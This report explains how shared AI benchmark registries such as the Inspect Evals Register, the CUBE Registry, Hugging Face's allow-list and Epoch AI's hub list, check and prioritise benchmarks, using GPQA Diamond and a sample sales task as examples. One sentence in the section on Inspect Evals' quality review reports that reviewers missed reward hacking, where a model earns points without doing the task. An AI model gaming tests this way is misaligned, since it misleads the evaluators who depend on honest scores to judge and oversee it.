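# How shared AI evaluation registries select and recommend benchmarks

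## What a shared evaluation registry is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to measure and compare AI models. A shared evaluation registry is a public catalogue where anyone can find benchmarks and, in most cases, run them. Some registries host the benchmarks' code, and others only link to it. A benchmark's entry in the registry is called its listing. A listing alone does not mean that anyone has checked the benchmark's quality.

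Shared registries arose because benchmarks are numerous and hard to run. By June 2026, Batzner, Nelaturu and Stachura (2026) had gathered scores on 2,273 different benchmarks in a database named Every Eval Ever. More than 300 benchmarks are agentic, meaning that the model takes many steps with tools in an environment instead of giving one answer. Many of these remain largely unknown because they are so hard to set up, according to *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026). Before shared collections appeared, each organisation tended to write its own code for the tests it wanted. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, the 2024 launch statement for a collection backed by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Allaire complained that this led to duplicated work without peer review.

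### One task from prompt to score

Suppose a task gives a model a folder containing a file of sales records, orders.csv, and the model must add up the amounts and write the total to a new file, total.txt. In the format of Harbor, an open-source framework from the team behind the agentic benchmark Terminal-Bench, this task would be a small directory. Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)* requires a text file with the instruction, a recipe for building the container (a sealed-off computing environment) where the work happens, a script that solves the task correctly, and a test script. A settings file adds limits, such as how long the agent may take.

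A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it the prompt and tools and carries out its actions. Here the harness sends the model the instruction and offers it a command line. The model replies with a command to display orders.csv, and the harness runs the command in the container and returns the output. The model then writes a short script to sum the column, and the harness runs the script, which saves 1284.50 to total.txt.

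Once the model stops, a program or judge called the verifier checks whether the model solved the task. In this case the verifier is the test script, which compares the file with the correct total and records a reward of 1 or 0. Anthropic calls each attempt a "trial" and runs several per task, because a model's output varies from run to run. The benchmark score is usually the average reward over all tasks and trials. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and result.

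Transcripts are most useful when the reward is 0. If a model writes "$1,284.50" and the test script accepts only "1284.50", the model scores zero for a correct answer, and anyone who reads the transcript can see why. Something similar happened on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions on which random guessing earns about 25%. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes benchmark results, recorded an average of 15% for the model Yi-34B-Chat over 16 runs. The model had often put its answers in the wrong format, and Epoch AI's scoring code gives no points for those.

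An implementation is the code that runs a benchmark in a given framework, and one benchmark can have several. Another programmer might rebuild the sales task with a longer prompt, a shorter time limit and a test script that accepts dollar signs. Both versions would have the same name but could give different scores. On GPQA Diamond, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55% in Epoch AI's 16 runs, give or take 3 points, while the figure reported at its release was 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but cannot say which ones, since organisations often leave out the prompt and the temperature (the setting for how random a model's output is). Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that every stage of the process involves choices that can change the result and can also introduce bugs.

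A benchmark can also lose its value with age. It becomes saturated when the leading models all solve nearly all its tasks, so their scores no longer tell them apart. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classed 13 of the 54 benchmarks tested, including GPQA Diamond, as largely saturated, with leading models scoring above 90%. A benchmark becomes contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. A model trained on the sales task could write 1284.50 without opening the file. To reduce the risk, Epoch AI makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA before reading its transcripts, which keeps out bots that gather text for training.

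### Five kinds of registry

A code collection stores the benchmark implementations themselves. Inspect Evals, which gathers benchmarks for UK AISI's evaluation framework Inspect, was a code collection until May 2026 and came to hold more than 120 implementations in one package. A user installs the package and runs a benchmark with a single command. But the maintainers must review every contribution and keep all the code working together. They concluded in Inspect Evals' *About the Register* that they could not sustain this as the collection grew.

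The Inspect Evals Register, which now takes all new submissions, holds pointers to code that contributors keep in their own repositories. Contributors submit a short file with the code's address and the exact version to use, and Inspect Evals generates a page with the commands for fetching and running it. The CUBE Registry, which a team led by staff at the software company ServiceNow proposed in March 2026, applies the same idea to agentic benchmarks. It holds descriptive data such as licences, memory needs and the number of tasks, while the code is hosted on PyPI, the standard download site for Python software. The registry was at an early stage, with nine benchmarks in the CUBE format.

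Harbor's adapters are programs that convert existing benchmarks into a common format, with directories like the one for the sales task. Without a common format, someone would have to connect every agent to every benchmark separately. Harbor supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks in May 2026, which would have required at least 1,760 connections. With one adapter per benchmark and one integration per agent, it needed a little over 100. Each converted benchmark, or port, is a new implementation, so its scores may differ from the original's. To check that they agree, contributors have to run parity experiments, in which the same model and harness attempt both versions.

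Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets, offers a platform listing, which is a label on material the site already hosts. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) dates the feature to 5 February 2026. A dataset's owner adds a configuration file and asks Hugging Face to put the dataset on its allow-list. The dataset's page then shows a "Benchmark" tag and a leaderboard, which draws its scores from the pages of individual models. Anyone can submit a score. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a score gets a "verified" badge only if it comes from a run on the company's own computing service with Inspect. The badge does not indicate whether the benchmark itself is good.

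A results hub mainly publishes scores. Epoch AI's hub combines scores from its own runs with scores from official leaderboards and other primary sources. Readers can open the transcripts of most of Epoch AI's own runs. Epoch AI knows less about how outside results were produced, and where possible it relies on the benchmark's creators to have checked them.

These registries are less independent than they look because some share code or formats. Epoch AI built its tests for GPQA Diamond and for MATH Level 5, a set of mathematics problems, on code from Inspect Evals, and Hugging Face based its configuration format on Inspect. Reusing code saves work but also copies any mistakes in it. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, an account of running Inspect Evals, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) warned that errors in its implementations could spread through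 the research community. They also warned that central repositories could create "evaluation monocultures" that miss important abilities. If two registries report the same score from the same code, the agreement is weak evidence that the score is right.

### Four claims about a benchmark

The maintainers of a registry can make four claims about a benchmark, and each needs its own evidence. The sales task shows how a claim can be true even though something else is wrong with the benchmark.

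| Claim | What supports it | What can still be wrong with the sales task |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark exists | A public address and a fixed version of the code | The container no longer builds |
| Its code runs | A complete run, ideally with a reference solution that earns full marks | The prompt differs from the original, so nobody can compare the scores |
| Its scores match the original | The same model and harness score about the same on both implementations | The original verifier rejects "$1,284.50", and so does the copy |
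| The registry recommends it | A judgement that the benchmark is sound and still worth running | Leading models have since come to solve it every time |

The Inspect Evals Register verifies that a benchmark exists and, in part, that it runs. Automated checks confirm that the repository is public and contains the chosen version, and an AI reviewer confirms that each task file sets up a dataset and a scorer, but these checks do not include a complete run. CUBE goes further by requiring each package to include a few debug tasks and a scripted agent that is certain to solve them, so that anyone can test the whole sequence without paying for a language model. Contributors to the older Inspect Evals collection also tried to match the original scores. They ran leading models on part of each benchmark and, as Abbas and colleagues describe, investigated results that differed from the original by more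 than 5%.

A successful parity experiment is evidence that a port is faithful, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is good, because a faithful port also reproduces the original's faults. Shi and colleagues on the Harbor team kept only 82 of the 6,627 tasks in 54 ported benchmarks for Harbor-Index, their compact set for testing agents. Most of the others were too easy, but human reviewers also rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

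A reference benchmark is one that a registry or evaluator recommends as a standard point of comparison. A registry can recommend a benchmark without running it. For example, Epoch AI features some benchmarks that would be too expensive for it to run, and relies on outside evaluators for those.

### Who uses registries

Abbas and colleagues intended Inspect Evals for researchers who study evaluation itself or scaling laws (how performance grows as models get larger), analysts who process performance data for decision-makers, and technical teams who run internal tests against industry benchmarks. *Inspect Evals*, a funding proposal from Arcadia Impact, which runs the project, names UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, the think tank RAND and the non-profit evaluator METR as users. A funding proposal is not a neutral source on who uses the project, but UK AISI's involvement is clear because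 it funds the collection's development and maintenance.

These groups need different things from a listing. A researcher may find a saturated benchmark useful because years of old scores make it possible to trace progress. A team about to release a model will compare its result with other companies' published figures, so it needs an implementation whose scores match those of the original. An analyst who briefs officials may never run any code, and so relies almost entirely on the published scores being comparable and on someone having chosen the right benchmarks to look at.

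### Why the choice of benchmarks matters

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of evaluation practice, defines a benchmark as something that a community of researchers typically chooses as a shared framework for comparing models. Companies' announcements of new models show much less sharing than this suggests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 model builders mentioned in their 2025 release announcements for their paper *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They chose builders with strong results in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between models' answers, and models listed as notable in Stanford's AI Index. Seven of the builders are Western, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four are Chinese, including Alibaba and DeepSeek.

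The dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 231 benchmarks and 139 model releases, 112 of which highlighted at least one benchmark. The researchers collected the benchmark names by hand from press releases and company blogs. They left out research papers and model cards (the technical documents that accompany a model) because they wanted to study what companies advertise to the public. They generally merged variants of the same benchmark under one name and, for the analysis, counted different sizes of a model as one release.

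Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one builder, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, was the most common benchmark, but it appeared in only 46.8% of releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

The headline percentages somewhat overstate the problem. They give a benchmark that appeared once the same weight as AIME 2025, and 74.5% of announcements included at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The study also covers models that generate images, audio or video as well as text, and nobody would expect all of these to share tests. Still, a reader who wants to compare two models will often find few scores in common, and the shared benchmarks may be described differently. LiveCodeBench was introduced as a test of coding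 ability, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills.

Popularity is also a poor guide to quality. The research organisation FutureHouse reported in July 2025 that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions came after that report. The criticism clearly did not stop companies from using the benchmark, but this does not prove that they ignored it, since the benchmark was new in 2025 and its use was likely to grow anyway. Companies also have an interest in which benchmarks are selected, because 36 of the 231 were wholly or partly the work of a builder that used them on its own models.

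Baack and colleagues found no benchmark in the dataset for bias, resistance to malicious instructions or any other safety concern. Companies usually report such results in model cards, which the study left out. A registry that chose benchmarks by their popularity in release announcements would therefore include many mathematics benchmarks but no safety benchmarks.

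## Deciding what a listing promises

Registry maintainers must decide whether to check a benchmark's quality before listing it. Checking first gives users some assurance about each listing, but the catalogue grows only as fast as the maintainers can review. With open listing, they set a few technical conditions, publish what they know about each benchmark and leave users to judge. Inspect Evals started with quality checks and switched to open listing on 8 May 2026.

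### Why Inspect Evals dropped its quality gate

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a set of examples for the Inspect framework and officially launched that November. Contributors submitted code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer reviews before merging into the project. Inspect Evals described two conflicts that led it to stop accepting new benchmarks through pull requests.

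One trade-off was between stable results and ease of use. Installing all the benchmarks as one package was convenient for users. But a benchmark's results are stable only if the versions of its software libraries stay the same, and two benchmarks may need different versions of the same library, which a Python environment cannot hold together. If the maintainers fix the versions, users cannot install some benchmarks together, but if they leave the versions open, an update can break a benchmark or change its scores. Arcadia Impact reported in 2025 that some evaluations had stopped working when Hugging Face's software moved to version 4.0.0, and that others could start to behave differently without anyone noticing. Separate containers would keep the libraries apart, but the maintainers thought them too awkward for users.

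The other conflict was between quality and accessibility. Users wanted benchmarks they could trust, and the maintainers knew of no way to guarantee that without thorough checks. But checking every submission thoroughly put contributors off and took a lot of staff time. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact had asked for funding for three full-time staff and received enough for 1.2. It estimated that it had about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most contributions and bug reports on schedule. These figures come from a funding appeal, but they are consistent with what the maintainers did eight months later.

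The maintainers cite Helm as a precedent. Helm installs software on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, using packages called charts. The project once kept its charts in a single repository, which grew too large to sustain. Chart authors now keep their own repositories, and people can find the charts through a central site, Artifact Hub.

Helm's experience supports moving the code out more than it supports dropping the checks. Moving the code settles the library conflict, because users now install each new benchmark separately. But a registry could still require a full review of code it does not host. A faulty chart also tends to fail visibly when someone installs it, whereas a faulty benchmark can keep producing believable scores.

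Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still includes the older selection criteria, which favour established and difficult benchmarks from credible sources. These criteria are now only advice, as is the quality checklist that reviewers used to enforce, so a benchmark can enter the Register without meeting either.

### How a benchmark enters the Register

A contributor first prepares the code repository. It needs a pyproject.toml file, which tells Python how to install the project, and it must name Inspect as a dependency. Each task must also carry Inspect's "@task" label so that the framework can find it. Inspect Evals listed only these three requirements in its submission guide as of 16 June 2026, but its background page, as of 20 June, also required contributors to pin external assets. The list of four is more recent, so contributors should treat it as current, although none of the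 automatic checks in the guide tests for pinned assets.

Pinning an asset means fixing a download, such as a dataset, to one version. Suppose the sales task fetched orders.csv from a website. If the site's owner changed the figures, the verifier would reject correct answers even though the benchmark's code had stayed the same.

Next, the contributor writes eval.yaml, a short text file for the Register's own repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The file gives the benchmark's title and description, the address of the source repository, the location of each task and the names of the benchmark's maintainers. It also contains the commit pin, a 40-character identifier that refers to a single saved state, or commit, of the source repository. Users who follow the listing's instructions get exactly that version, whatever the benchmark's authors have changed since.

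The contributor runs a script that validates the file and generates the listing page, then opens a pull request. Ordinary scripts check every submission. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, also reviews new entries and any change to an entry's source address, commit, tasks, title or description.

| Check | Run by | What it confirms | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Script | The request adds no more than ten benchmarks | The contributor must fix it |
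| Format | Script | eval.yaml has the required fields, with valid values | The contributor must fix it |
| Access | Script | The source is a public GitHub repository | The contributor must fix it |
| Commit pin | Script | The full identifier exists in that repository | The contributor must fix it |
| Duplicates | Script | No other listing uses the same identifier or task names | The contributor must fix it |
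| Task function | Claude | Each task exists where the file places it | A maintainer can waive it |
| Runnability | Claude | Each task file sets up a dataset and a scorer | A maintainer can waive it |
| Description | Claude | The title and description match the code | A maintainer can waive it |
| Security | Claude | The code does nothing dangerous, such as stealing passwords | A maintainer can waive it |
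| Similar names | Claude | No existing benchmark has a confusingly similar name | The contributor gets a warning only |

A contributor who thinks a check wrongly blocked their submission can comment "/appeal" to alert the maintainers. Appeals only help with wrongful blocks, so if Claude passes a benchmark that does not work, a human reviewer or a user has to notice the mistake. Before merging, the reviewer also asks the people listed in the file as the benchmark's maintainers to acknowledge the listing, so authors should learn of it if someone else submits their work.

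Scores on a listing get less scrutiny than the code. A contributor can include an evaluation report with results for several models, and a script checks its format. Claude's review does not check the scores, and a change to the report alone does not trigger it. The report records the commit on which the contributor ran the models, which may be older than the one users now download. A careful reader will compare the two commits before trying to reproduce a score.

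The listing does not change when the authors change their code. To update it, someone has to open a new pull request with a new commit identifier, and that submitter, not the registry, vouches for the benchmark at that version. If the new code behaves differently, Inspect Evals suggests, but does not require, that the submitter run the models again.

### The CUBE Registry and its "Degraded" label

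The CUBE Registry also leaves the code with its authors, but it sets more technical conditions. The AI Alliance, a network of companies and research institutions, hosts it. The AI Alliance's *CUBE Registry* describes three checks that can block an entry. One confirms that the entry is new or that the submitter owns it. Another installs the package in a sealed container and inspects its interface, which takes about two minutes. In the third, a language model reads the entry and returns "PASS" or "CONCERN". An entry that passes all three can enter the registry without human review, unless it comes from an outside copy of the repository, in which case a maintainer has to merge it.

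None of these checks runs a task. GitHub's machines do attempt one of the package's debug tasks before the merge, but a failure does not block the entry. Most real agentic benchmarks need containers, virtual machines or large disks that those machines cannot provide, so requiring a pass would have excluded nearly all of them. The full test runs after listing, on rented cloud machines. Lacoste and colleagues describe it as a stress test that checks that tasks reset cleanly, that parallel tasks do not interfere with each other and that the benchmark stays within its declared memory and disk limits. If a benchmark fails, the registry keeps it in the catalogue but notifies its authors and marks it "Degraded" until they fix it.

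This compromise is sensible in principle, because users can still find a broken benchmark and see that it is broken, but the label was hard to interpret in practice. In June 2026, the AI Alliance's pages for four of the best-known agentic benchmarks, *Terminal-Bench 2*, *SWE-bench Verified*, *OSWorld* and *SWE-bench Live*, carried the "Degraded" label. But the pages for Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-bench Verified also stated that the full test had not yet run. The pages for *WebArena Verified* and *MiniWob++* stated the same, yet both had the status "Active". A user could not tell from either label whether a benchmark had passed. The full test may not have run because these entries list their infrastructure as "local", while the test uses the cloud providers that an entry names.

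The descriptive data has gaps too. Lacoste and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to filter benchmarks by hardware needs, but the resources field was empty in the entries for Terminal-Bench 2, SWE-bench Verified and WebArena Verified. The licence fields are more informative. Each entry gives one licence for the CUBE code and another for the benchmark, since the two often differ, and links to the source. Another field can hold warnings, such as the note that WebArena Verified runs copies of six web platforms, including GitLab and Wikipedia. The submitter supplies all of this, and the AI Alliance does not verify the licences.

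Each benchmark's page also has a reproducibility journal, where people record their own runs. A record gives the benchmark version, the average score and the number of tasks that ended in success, failure, a system error or the step limit. These categories separate wrong answers from environment crashes, which also lower the score but don't reflect the model's ability. Nobody can edit a past record, so people make corrections by adding a new record that refers to the old one. The AI Alliance does not check or rank the scores. The journal is meant to reveal drift, a change in the score of the same model and harness over time, but that takes many records. In June 2026, Terminal-Bench 2 had two records, and SWE-bench Verified and WebArena Verified had none.

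### Hugging Face's allow-list

Hugging Face's site automatically validates an applicant's configuration file, eval.yaml, but the company decides which benchmarks join the allow-list and has not published its criteria. The system launched with the company's 4 February post, *Community Evals* (2026). Hugging Face started with a shortlist of four benchmarks and planned to expand to "the most relevant" ones.

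This eval.yaml differs from the Register's file of the same name. It only has to contain a name, a description and an identifier for each task. If the owner chooses Inspect as the evaluation framework, the file must also specify the prompts, the steps that produce an answer and the scoring method, so that others can repeat the run. Owners who choose another framework can leave these out, so two benchmarks with the same tag may differ greatly in how easily an outsider can run them.

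Hugging Face's documentation gave no criteria for the allow-list in March 2026 and still had none by 4 December. The documentation tells applicants to "get in touch" but doesn't say where. Applicants have tried to work out the rules from the company's replies. In Hugging Face's *New Benchmark Dataset* discussion, a staff member promptly accepted Encyclo-K, a knowledge test whose owners had already added the file. The same staff member told another benchmark's developers that the company was limiting the number of benchmarks for now so that it could build up the ones it already had.

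In *Add haifan-gong/CTGroundBench to the Benchmark allow-list*, Gong asked Hugging Face to list a benchmark on CT scans. A user of the company's forum then traced three successful applications, giving the fullest account of the process. All three had a valid eval.yaml, a framework that Hugging Face recognised and a public discussion on the dataset's page. Staff also wanted scores on the pages of individual models, and in two cases they asked for labels showing which harness had produced each score. Hugging Face listed CHI-Bench before its team had submitted these scores, but listed ResearchClawBench after its team had done so.

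In *Add new official benchmark on the Hub*, WildClawBench's developers received an encouraging reply that set three conditions. They confirmed that they had met them, then waited weeks without an answer. The forum user later found that Hugging Face had added the benchmark after its developers registered their framework's name through a separate pull request. In these cases, the visible staff requests were about formats and labels. Staff may also have judged the benchmarks' quality, but outsiders cannot know what standard they applied.

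The site's vocabulary suggests more than this. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* calls the listed benchmarks "official" and describes a "verified" score as independently verified. The launch post went further and claimed that verified badges prove that others can reproduce the results. A run on the company's own service rules out an invented number, but it cannot show that a second run would give the same score. EvalEval, which collects evaluation results, uses "verified" in almost the opposite sense. Its checkmark means that an organisation submitted the results from its own account, so a company can earn one by reporting its own scores.

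A leaderboard can also be missing scores or whole models. A score submitted by an outsider is visible while its pull request is open, but the model's author can remove it by closing the request. Benchmark maintainers can hide a model whose results they dispute, and the site then re-ranks the others. Both powers help against false scores, but they also let an author remove an unflattering one. Scores are stored on models' own pages, so a model available only through a company's paid service may have nowhere to list them. InfoQ (2026) reported that Hugging Face does not intend the system to replace existing benchmarks or closed evaluations, and these gaps are a good reason not to use it that way.

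### Who keeps a benchmark working

Arcadia Impact ran Inspect Evals from January 2025 under a contract with UK AISI. For September to November 2025 it expected £53,000 from the institute, and it also raised $50,000 from individual grant-makers to cover its staff costs. Two of those grant-makers, Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn, thought a larger funder should take over. By November 2026 the maintainer was Generality Labs, a London non-profit, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the page for the package's latest version.

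In May 2026 anyone could submit a bug fix to the older collection. By November the maintainers accepted code changes only from contributors they had approved in advance. Everyone else has to report the problem and upload logs of a run that demonstrates it. The maintainers gave no reason in the notice, but a likely one is that reviews take time, especially now that AI can write a plausible fix in minutes. The May rules already required a person to review and test AI-written code before submitting it. Logs help the maintainers see whether a fault is real and how serious it is, but a user without approval who has already written a good fix can't submit it.

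Whoever changes a benchmark needs to tell users when old and new scores are no longer comparable. Inspect Evals does this with task versions for benchmarks in the older collection. As a rule of thumb, it raises the version number if a change could affect the results or how users call the task. If someone altered the sales task's verifier to accept "$1,284.50", the version would have to rise because some models would now score higher. Correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation would not require a new version. A commit pin is stricter but less informative, because the identifier changes after any edit and doesn't show whether the scores are affected. A registry that points to outside code would benefit from showing both the task version and the commit pin.

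Outside code can also lose its maintainer, and the Register's guide has no rule for abandoned repositories. A pinned version will keep working for a while without maintenance, but it may break if an online service it depends on closes or a library it needs no longer installs. If the owner deletes the repository or makes it private, new users cannot get the code. The access check runs only when someone submits a change to the listing, so a dead link could stay in the catalogue unnoticed. Someone else could copy the code and submit a pull request that points the listing to the copy, but nobody is required to.

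In the CUBE Registry, only a registered author can update an entry, which protects the authors but makes it harder for others to maintain an abandoned benchmark. Any registry that relies on outside code could reduce these risks by testing its links on a schedule, archiving the code where the licence allows, and naming someone who can take over a listing.

### Is open listing worth the loss of checks?

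The quality review at Inspect Evals gave less assurance than its length might suggest. In September 2025, six staff at UK AISI and two at CAISI sent Arcadia Impact detailed feedback. This and earlier interviews revealed crashes, badly configured tools and undetected reward hacking, in which a model earns points without doing the task as intended. Some users distrusted the implementations enough to run their own checks, while others praised the collection's quality in statements for a funding appeal. The complaints show that some faults got past the reviewers, but not how many the reviewers caught.

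If a registry doesn't review benchmarks before listing them, users have to do more of the checking. One good review by the registry could replace twenty separate ones if twenty teams run the sales task. If only one team ever runs it, reviewing it in advance saves no work, and the maintainers could have spent the time on a more popular benchmark. This favours a mixed policy of listing many benchmarks and reviewing the ones people use most.

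Lacoste and colleagues also argue for breadth on the grounds that if researchers test agents on only a small standard set, they risk tailoring the agents to those tasks, and the set may lose touch with real work as the field advances. This is a good argument against recommending too few benchmarks, but it does not show that a registry should leave the others unchecked. Open registration may not bring in many benchmarks either. In April 2026, only ten of the 300 or so agentic benchmarks were available in the CUBE format, according to the AI Alliance. The project was only weeks old, but much work remains even when registration is easy, because someone still has to convert each benchmark.

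Wider coverage can also confuse users. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue that combines Inspect Evals with Harbor's ports, lists the computer science benchmark Frontier-CS twice, once with 238 problems and once with 172. DS-1000, a set of data science problems, also appears twice, once as a test of single answers and once as an agentic task. Both versions may be useful, but anyone who reports a DS-1000 score needs to say which one they used.

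Open listing works best when users can see what the registry has and has not checked. In June 2026 Inspect Evals was still promising to add information about quality standards to its listings "over the coming weeks". It was considering a combined score or a checklist. A checklist would be more useful, because a combined score could hide a broken verifier behind good documentation. Each item should give the date of the check and the commit checked, since the result may not hold for later versions.

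The maintainers are also considering baseline standards for listing a benchmark. A good candidate is to require one complete run with a reference solution, such as the scripted agent in a CUBE package. This would keep out benchmarks that do not work at all, without requiring anyone to judge a benchmark's importance.

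## Screening candidates for credibility, adoption and difficulty

Even a registry that lists almost any benchmark has to decide which ones its staff should spend time on. Batzner and colleagues found scores for 2,273 benchmarks, and a reviewer who spent one working day on each would need about nine years. Maintainers therefore start with quick checks of who made a benchmark, who uses it, and whether leading models still fail at it. Inspect Evals and Epoch AI have both published their screening questions.

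### Inspect Evals' seven priorities

Until May 2026, Inspect Evals used seven priorities to decide which new benchmarks to accept. They remain a useful model because most of them specify what evidence would show that a benchmark meets them.

Two of the priorities concern reputation. A well-established benchmark is one that other researchers use or cite, ideally in published work. A credibly sourced benchmark comes from a major AI company such as OpenAI, a credible academic group, or a well-known evaluation organisation such as METR. Work from less prominent sources got lower priority. The maintainers generally refused unpublished benchmarks that individuals had designed alone and nobody else used, unless there was strong evidence that the work was credible and useful. The sales task from the first section would meet neither criterion, even if it were well built.

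Inspect Evals considers a benchmark challenging if leading models still struggle with it or if their scores differ meaningfully, even when every model passes most of it. It also prefers agentic tasks, which involve tools, planning or several steps, to simple questions and answers. It doesn't require them, though, and the collection includes many question sets.

The remaining three conditions concern whether a contributor can build the benchmark correctly. A clearly scoped benchmark has a well-defined dataset, task structure and scoring method. A verifiable one gives other people enough to replicate it, ideally the original working code, or at least clear documentation of the data and scoring. A comparable one has a published result for at least one leading model, so reviewers can check that the new implementation produces a similar score. The maintainers could waive this last condition for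 a "strong strategic need", a phrase they do not define. A new test of a dangerous ability with no published results yet could plausibly qualify.

Abbas and colleagues describe the roadmap that the maintainers used to decide the order of work on benchmarks that met the priorities. The maintainers collected candidates from technical reports, a newsletter on AI evaluation and suggestions from users. They gave each one a priority and a score for how hard it would be to implement, and noted which abilities it covered. They moved benchmarks in the least-covered areas up the list. They advertised the ones they most wanted as open tasks on GitHub, and organised volunteers into five-week cohorts, each with one project manager and five to ten engineers.

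Under this system, a decent benchmark in an empty category can beat a better one in a crowded category. This corrects a weakness of choosing by popularity, which would have selected no safety benchmarks from the 2025 release announcements. But the maintainers can only see gaps at the level of the categories they use. Inspect Evals had nine, including coding, mathematics and safeguards, and Abbas and colleagues concede that these may be too rigid. The safeguards category would look full if it had ten tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, even if it had no tests of any other safeguard.

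### Epoch AI's two rules

Unlike Inspect Evals, which distributes code, Epoch AI publishes scores. It applies different rules to the benchmarks it runs and the results it imports. It chose the first benchmarks to run because they were convenient, not yet saturated and frequently used by researchers and practitioners. As models improved, it added harder ones, such as a set of mock competition problems when MATH Level 5 was approaching saturation.

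When importing results, Epoch AI prioritises benchmarks that best capture economically valuable, real-world tasks. It also looks for rigorous evaluation, wide use and benchmarks that would be too expensive to run itself. A high running cost therefore makes Epoch less likely to run a benchmark but more likely to import its results.

| Consideration | Inspect Evals | Epoch AI's own runs | Epoch AI's imported results |
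|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Models struggle or their scores differ | Not yet saturated | Not stated |
| Adoption | Use or citations in research | Frequent use | Wide reference |
| Source | Known laboratory, academic group or evaluator | Not stated | Not stated |
| Economic value | Not stated | Not stated | A priority |
| Running cost | Not stated | Must be convenient | High cost is a reason to import |
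| Existing scores | At least one leading model | Epoch AI produces them | Must come from a rigorous evaluation |

The difference over economic value matters in practice because the benchmarks closest to real work are often the hardest to put in a code collection. The first question in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) is whether AI can move from narrow tasks to messy, open-ended jobs. The examples include the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare AI's work on real freelance projects with a human's, and Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. A café has no fixed dataset, and nobody can replicate its results by installing a package. Under Inspect Evals' priorities, it would do badly on scope and verification, however much people learned from it about AI's economic effects.

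Cost is also becoming harder to avoid. Epoch AI notes that realistic tests of AI research need so many expensive chips that they are costly at some scales and impractical at others. A registry that holds only code can list such a benchmark cheaply, but few of its users could afford to run it. Inspect Evals scores implementation difficulty in its roadmap, and a score for the price of a full run would be at least as useful to its users.

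### GPQA Diamond in 2024 and in 2026

GPQA consists of biology, chemistry and physics questions designed so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts with PhDs scored 65% on GPQA, while skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. The Diamond subset has 198 questions that expert validators answered correctly but no more than one in three non-experts did. Epoch AI (2024) launched its hub on 27 November 2024 with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5.

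At that time GPQA Diamond met every condition of Epoch AI's rule for its own runs. It was convenient because a short program can mark multiple-choice answers and Epoch AI could afford to run most models 16 times. Researchers used it often, and it separated models well. On the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from Vals AI, another evaluator, scores for some of that autumn's main models range from 48% for Mistral Large to 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

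GPQA Diamond would also have met all of Inspect Evals' seven priorities except the preference for agentic tasks. The questions came from an academic team whose paper had passed peer review, the dataset and scoring were clear, and working code existed. Companies had published scores that a new implementation could aim to match. Epoch AI later compared developers' scores with its own runs and found close agreement in most cases.

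In 2026 GPQA Diamond's origin still made it as credible as before, and its adoption had grown to well over a thousand citations. But it was no longer difficult for the best models. On 1 September 2026, the top five on Vals AI's leaderboard scored between 93.94% and 95.45%, a gap of three questions, and Artificial Analysis reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. GPQA Diamond would now fail Epoch AI's difficulty test, and Inspect Evals maintainers would have little reason to prioritize it.

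Evaluators have responded differently. Vals AI archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models. Epoch AI calls it "clearly saturated", yet its *Included benchmarks* lists it among the internal evaluations used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 59 benchmarks into one measure. Keeping it there is reasonable because the index covers models from 2023 onwards, and a test that the early models mostly failed helps place them on the same scale as later ones.

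Credibility and adoption tend to hold or grow as a benchmark ages, while difficulty declines. A maintainer who checks all three only once, at the start, will end up with a list of respected benchmarks that no longer separate the best models. The maintainer therefore needs to record the date of the difficulty check and the scores used for it.

Finding a replacement has also become more expensive. Epoch AI argues that the recipe behind GPQA is obsolete. That recipe called for text-only questions that are easy to grade, quick to attempt and easier for human experts than for models. New benchmarks can still be hard if their designers give up one of these features, but they take more time and money to make. In 2024 Epoch AI could choose a benchmark that was both convenient and unsaturated, but that combination is now harder to find.

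### How to measure saturation

A top score of 95% clearly leaves little room for improvement, but a benchmark on which the best model scores 80% and four others are close behind is harder to judge. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. This definition requires no fixed score or comparison with humans. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far below that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model might pull ahead.

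Their saturation index uses the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅, written as fractions, and the number of test questions, n. The first step is to estimate how large a gap could arise by chance:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Dividing the actual gap by this estimate gives R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE. The index is S = exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when it is large. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high.

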